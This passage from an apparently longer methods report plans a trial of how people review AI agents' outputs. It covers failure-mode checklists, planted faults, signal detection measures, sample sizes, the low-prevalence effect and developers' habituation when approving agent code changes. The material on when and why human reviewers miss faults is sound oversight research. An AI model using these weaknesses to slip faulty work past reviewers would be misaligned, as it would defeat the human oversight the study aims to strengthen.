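| Instruction | A request to look for faults | "This answer may be wrong. Look for faults before you accept it." |
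| General explanation | The instruction and an account of the agent's reasoning | The agent looked for student apartments, sorted them by price and took the cheapest |
| Failure-mode evidence | The instruction and checks for likely faults, each beside the relevant part of the record | Compare the city in the request with this location box |
| Irrelevant failure modes | The instruction and equally long checks for faults that these outputs don't have | Check that the agent converted this price into the right currency |

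Four of the groups get the instruction because a plain instruction alone had a strong effect on code reviewers. If only the people with failure-mode evidence received it, they might do better because of the instruction rather than the evidence. The trial therefore doesn't test an explanation without an instruction, but many earlier experiments have.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
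| Instruction and output alone | The effect of telling people to look |
| Explanation and instruction | What an explanation adds or takes away |
| Evidence and explanation | Which of the two helps reviewers more |
| Evidence and irrelevant failure modes | Whether it matters that the checks name the right faults |
| Irrelevant failure modes and instruction | The effect of extra reading and of seeing any list of failures |

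Before collecting any data, the team should name evidence versus explanation as its main comparison. Comparing every pair of the five groups would give the team ten chances to find a difference that is due to luck.

The materials also have to be fair. The explanation should be as clear as the team can make it and the same length as the checks. Whoever writes the checks should work from earlier runs and not see the test outputs, or the checks will fit those outputs better than they would fit new ones. The irrelevant checks have to be plausible, because reviewers would ignore a question about software tests when reviewing an apartment search.

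Each person stays in one group, because a reviewer who has learned that the agent sometimes searches the wrong city will still know it on the next task. Participants in the HANSEL study alternated between two displays, which requires fewer people but allows this carryover.

### Choosing the outputs

The trial needs both natural faults, which the agent made in ordinary work, and faults that the team plants. Natural faults are realistic, but experts may disagree about them or miss some. The team knows exactly which faults it planted, but these can be too obvious.

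*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) shows one way to plant faults, although it tested automatic checkers, not people. Its test set has 637 pairs, each with a faulty and a clean version from the same agent run. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a checker that flags everything scores zero. In a trial with people, each reviewer should see only one version from each pair.

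A test of reviewers that mixes sound and faulty work in realistic proportions contains few faults. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 950 routine outputs, 30 borderline ones and 20 with defects. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains only two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Sampling 40 outputs of each kind gives steadier figures, but the team then has to weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose the borderline outputs are sound, and reviewers wrongly reject half of them and 10% of the routine ones. The false-alarm rate would be 30% in the sample but only about 11% in ordinary work, where borderline outputs are much rarer.

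In the invented audit, a quarter of the web-research agent's outputs were faulty, so each reviewer in the trial could get 16 outputs, four of them faulty. The sheet would list three of the four faults, to test whether it draws attention away from unlisted ones. Only about one in eight faults in the audit was unlisted, so the team should weight these results too.

### What to measure

Reviewers should name each fault they find and say where it is. Someone who doesn't know which group each reviewer was in then decides whether that reviewer found the real fault.

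The trial should also record what reviewers do after they judge the AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases without one. The experts also caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors, so a trial with unusually large planted errors would overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

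Acting on a fault should take as much effort in the trial as it does at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If reviewers can reject an apartment with one click in the trial but have to redo the search at work, the trial will overstate the benefit.

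A higher detection rate can simply mean that reviewers reject more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, called sensitivity, from the willingness to reject, which depends on the person's criterion:

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A lower criterion means a person rejects more readily.

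Suppose a sheet raises detection from 60% to 75% but also raises false alarms from 10% to 20%. Sensitivity stays at about 1.5 while the criterion falls from 0.51 to 0.08, so reviewers have become more suspicious but no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

Explanations can have a similar effect, at least on AI reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports on 4,551 judgments by language models that checked work against rules. Elaborate explanations of procedure made some models reject correct work, but did not make the models miss errors. Overall accuracy would not have revealed that the models had changed their criterion for rejecting work.

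More suspicion can still be worthwhile, depending on the costs. The team can combine them in one figure:

loss = missed faults × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm + review time

Suppose a missed fault causes an hour of later work and a false alarm causes 15 minutes. For 100 outputs, 25 of them faulty:

| | Without the sheet | With the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | 10 | 6.25 |
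| False alarms | 7.5 | 15 |
| Later work | 712.5 min | 600 min |

The sheet saves 112.5 minutes of later work, so it pays only if it adds less than about 1.1 minutes to each review.

Participants should know how long a check takes and how much time a missed error wastes, because these determine how careful they should be. In one experiment, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told an AI reviewer to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%.

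Review time should include time spent reading the materials. Researchers should also collect a confidence rating after every decision and report the ratings for accepted faulty outputs separately, since earlier displays raised confidence much more clearly than accuracy.

### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of faulty outputs that each group has to judge is about

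n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power.

This formula requires independent judgments, but one person's judgments are usually correlated because a careful person tends to be careful on every output. If each person judges *m* faulty outputs and the correlation between one person's judgments is *r*, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With four faulty outputs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3 and each group needs about 195 judgments, or 49 people. The whole trial then needs 245 people. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the requirement to 285 judgments per group, so a small pilot is useful for estimating the correlation.

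At four minutes per output, each group would spend about 52 hours on its 784 reviews. It would judge 588 sound outputs, enough to detect a rise in the false alarm rate from 10% to 20% about nine times out of ten, if the correlation is again 0.1.

Each group makes only 49 judgments of unlisted faults, so the measured difference between two groups on these faults could be off by 19 points in either direction. The average also includes unlisted faults, so if the sheet helps only with listed ones, it has to raise detection of those by 20 points to raise the average by 15.

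Different people should also judge different outputs. If everyone judges the same four faulty outputs, the trial mostly measures how well people judge those four. With 40 faulty outputs to draw from, about five people in each group would see each one.

By this standard, the existing studies of agent review are very small. In the HANSEL study, people corrected the agent's wrong answers in 17 of 28 judgments with source links and 19 of 28 with HANSEL.

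If the judgments were independent, the true effect of HANSEL on wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 32. With 28 judgments per group, a trial would detect a real rise from 60% to 75% less than a quarter of the time. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the study would take about 700 independent judgments per group.

### Why people miss rare faults

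Half the answers in the HANSEL study were wrong. If far fewer are wrong in ordinary work, people may find a smaller share of the faults than they did in the study.

In visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

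Experts at work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 breast scans to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they were mixed with so many other scans that only about 1% of the total did. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 scans in a single session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic.

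The radiologists knew the single session was an experiment, so the session and the clinic differed in more than how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, but the difference was not significant.

A change in criterion explains most of the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts in criterion, possibly because journals favored striking results, so the true shift could be smaller.

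The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. If most displays contain nothing, this feedback keeps confirming that nothing is there. A test of review sheets should therefore give immediate feedback only if reviewers get it at work.

The rarity of each kind of fault may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if a quarter of an agent's outputs are faulty, reviewers could still miss a particular fault they rarely see.

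None of these experiments involved checking an agent's work, which takes minutes of reading rather than a look at an image. The effect could be smaller for that kind of review. But it would be risky to assume that a detection rate measured when 50% or even 25% of outputs were faulty will hold when the agent improves and only 2% are faulty.

At that rate, a reviewer would have to judge 200 outputs to see four faulty ones, and each group would need about 650 hours instead of 52. A team could run the shorter trial first, then check whichever materials worked best by planting faults in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with the scans.

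The effect is hard to correct directly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Of these, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

### Long runs of similar tasks

Many experiments on over-reliance have given people dozens of similar tasks in a row. Bansal and colleagues, for example, had workers judge 50 beer reviews each. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether such long runs make people careless and so exaggerate the problem.

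In one study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation with help from an AI. The AI was wrong about one biography in every block of five. As the blocks went on, people spent less time on each task and accepted more of the wrong answers. In the statistical model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last.

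Some participants did all ten blocks in one sitting, while others did them in short sessions of one block each, at least an hour apart. The short sessions did not clearly reduce over-reliance. Over those sessions, it fell slightly without explanations but rose with them. The groups were small, and people in the short sessions complained about how many there were. The experiment therefore can't show whether people got tired of the task or came to trust the AI more.

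In a trial of review sheets, the team can spread the faulty outputs evenly through the session and compare how well reviewers do on the early and late ones. If the sheet helps only on the first few outputs, an average over the whole session would hide that. In the DeepMind study, practised reviewers no longer benefited from quotations.

### How habits change over months

A session of an hour or two can't show what happens once checking becomes routine. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing the plans that coding agents write before starting work. Six described skimming the plans, limiting their time on them or moving straight past them. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

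Felder and colleagues also cite the largest study so far of how such habits develop. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 developers who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each developer's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of the developers approved more often in the later half, and 28% less often.

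A finer division into ten stages of experience shows a larger change:

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues looked for other explanations. The agents' changes did not get smaller, so size probably didn't make the later ones easier to review. Developers also didn't become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose.

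The study leans towards habituation as the explanation, meaning that people check less because earlier checks turned up little. The developers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on, however carefully they read it. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue got longer and not because reviewers read more closely.

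The study's biggest gap is that it did not measure code quality. The agents received updates during those months, and if their code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. The study shows that approval habits change with experience, but not that developers let more faults through.

Planted faults could settle that question, because the team already knows they are faults. Suppose that each month a team reviews 2,000 outputs and adds 20 more with planted faults. After six months it has 120 judgments, enough to estimate the overall detection rate to within about nine percentage points. The first three months and the last three have only 60 judgments each, so a fall in the detection rate between them would have to be about 18 points or more to be distinguishable from chance.

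The radiologists in the screening study had agreed to take part but didn't know which scans the researchers had added. The researchers also kept those scans out of the official records. A team that plants faults in an agent's outputs needs similar safeguards, including a way to withdraw every planted output before anyone acts on it.
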